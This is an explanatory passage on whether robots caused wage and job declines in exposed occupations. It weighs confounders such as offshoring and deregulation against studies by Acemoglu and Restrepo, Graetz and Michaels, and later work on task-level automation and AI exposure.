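Anthropic found that over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell more in jobs more exposed to robots than in other jobs. This is consistent with robots replacing people, but it doesn't show that robots caused the declines.

Some of the jobs most exposed to robots have suffered for other reasons. Sewing machine operators rank second in Sartor and colleagues' index. American clothing factories have lost most of their workers since the 1970s, mainly because production moved to countries with lower wages, where people still do the sewing. Truck drivers' pay fell after Congress deregulated the industry in 1980, long before trucks could drive themselves. Taxi drivers are highly exposed now, but robots can't have had much effect on their work before the 2020s. Jobs that involve simple, repeated physical tasks are exposed to imports and other kinds of machinery as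 well as robots, so the effects are hard to separate.

Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of factory robots by comparing places or industries that installed more robots with those that installed fewer. They have reached opposing conclusions, as Anthropic's earlier study notes. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007 and estimated that one more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) compared industries across 17 countries and found that robots raised productivity without significantly reducing total employment, although low-skilled workers' share of hours worked fell.

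The results may differ because the studies make different comparisons. If a car plant in one town buys robots and its cars become cheaper, the town may lose jobs while dealers and mechanics elsewhere gain some. A comparison between towns counts the loss in the first town but has trouble measuring the gains because they are spread across the country. Also, most of the robots in both studies were programmed factory arms, and their effects may be a poor guide to those of robots that can move from one job to another.

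The effect on a job also depends on which of its tasks robots can do. Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb argued in *O-Ring Automation* (2025) that if a product is only as good as its weakest step, employment may not fall until machines can do every task in the job. If a robot took over the welding, the welder would then still be employed to lift, climb and inspect, perhaps at higher pay if those skills are scarce. Menaka Hampole and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with AI. Exposure reduced demand for workers on average, but by less when it was concentrated in a few of their tasks, because they could spend more time on the others. This would help packers less, because they have very few other tasks.
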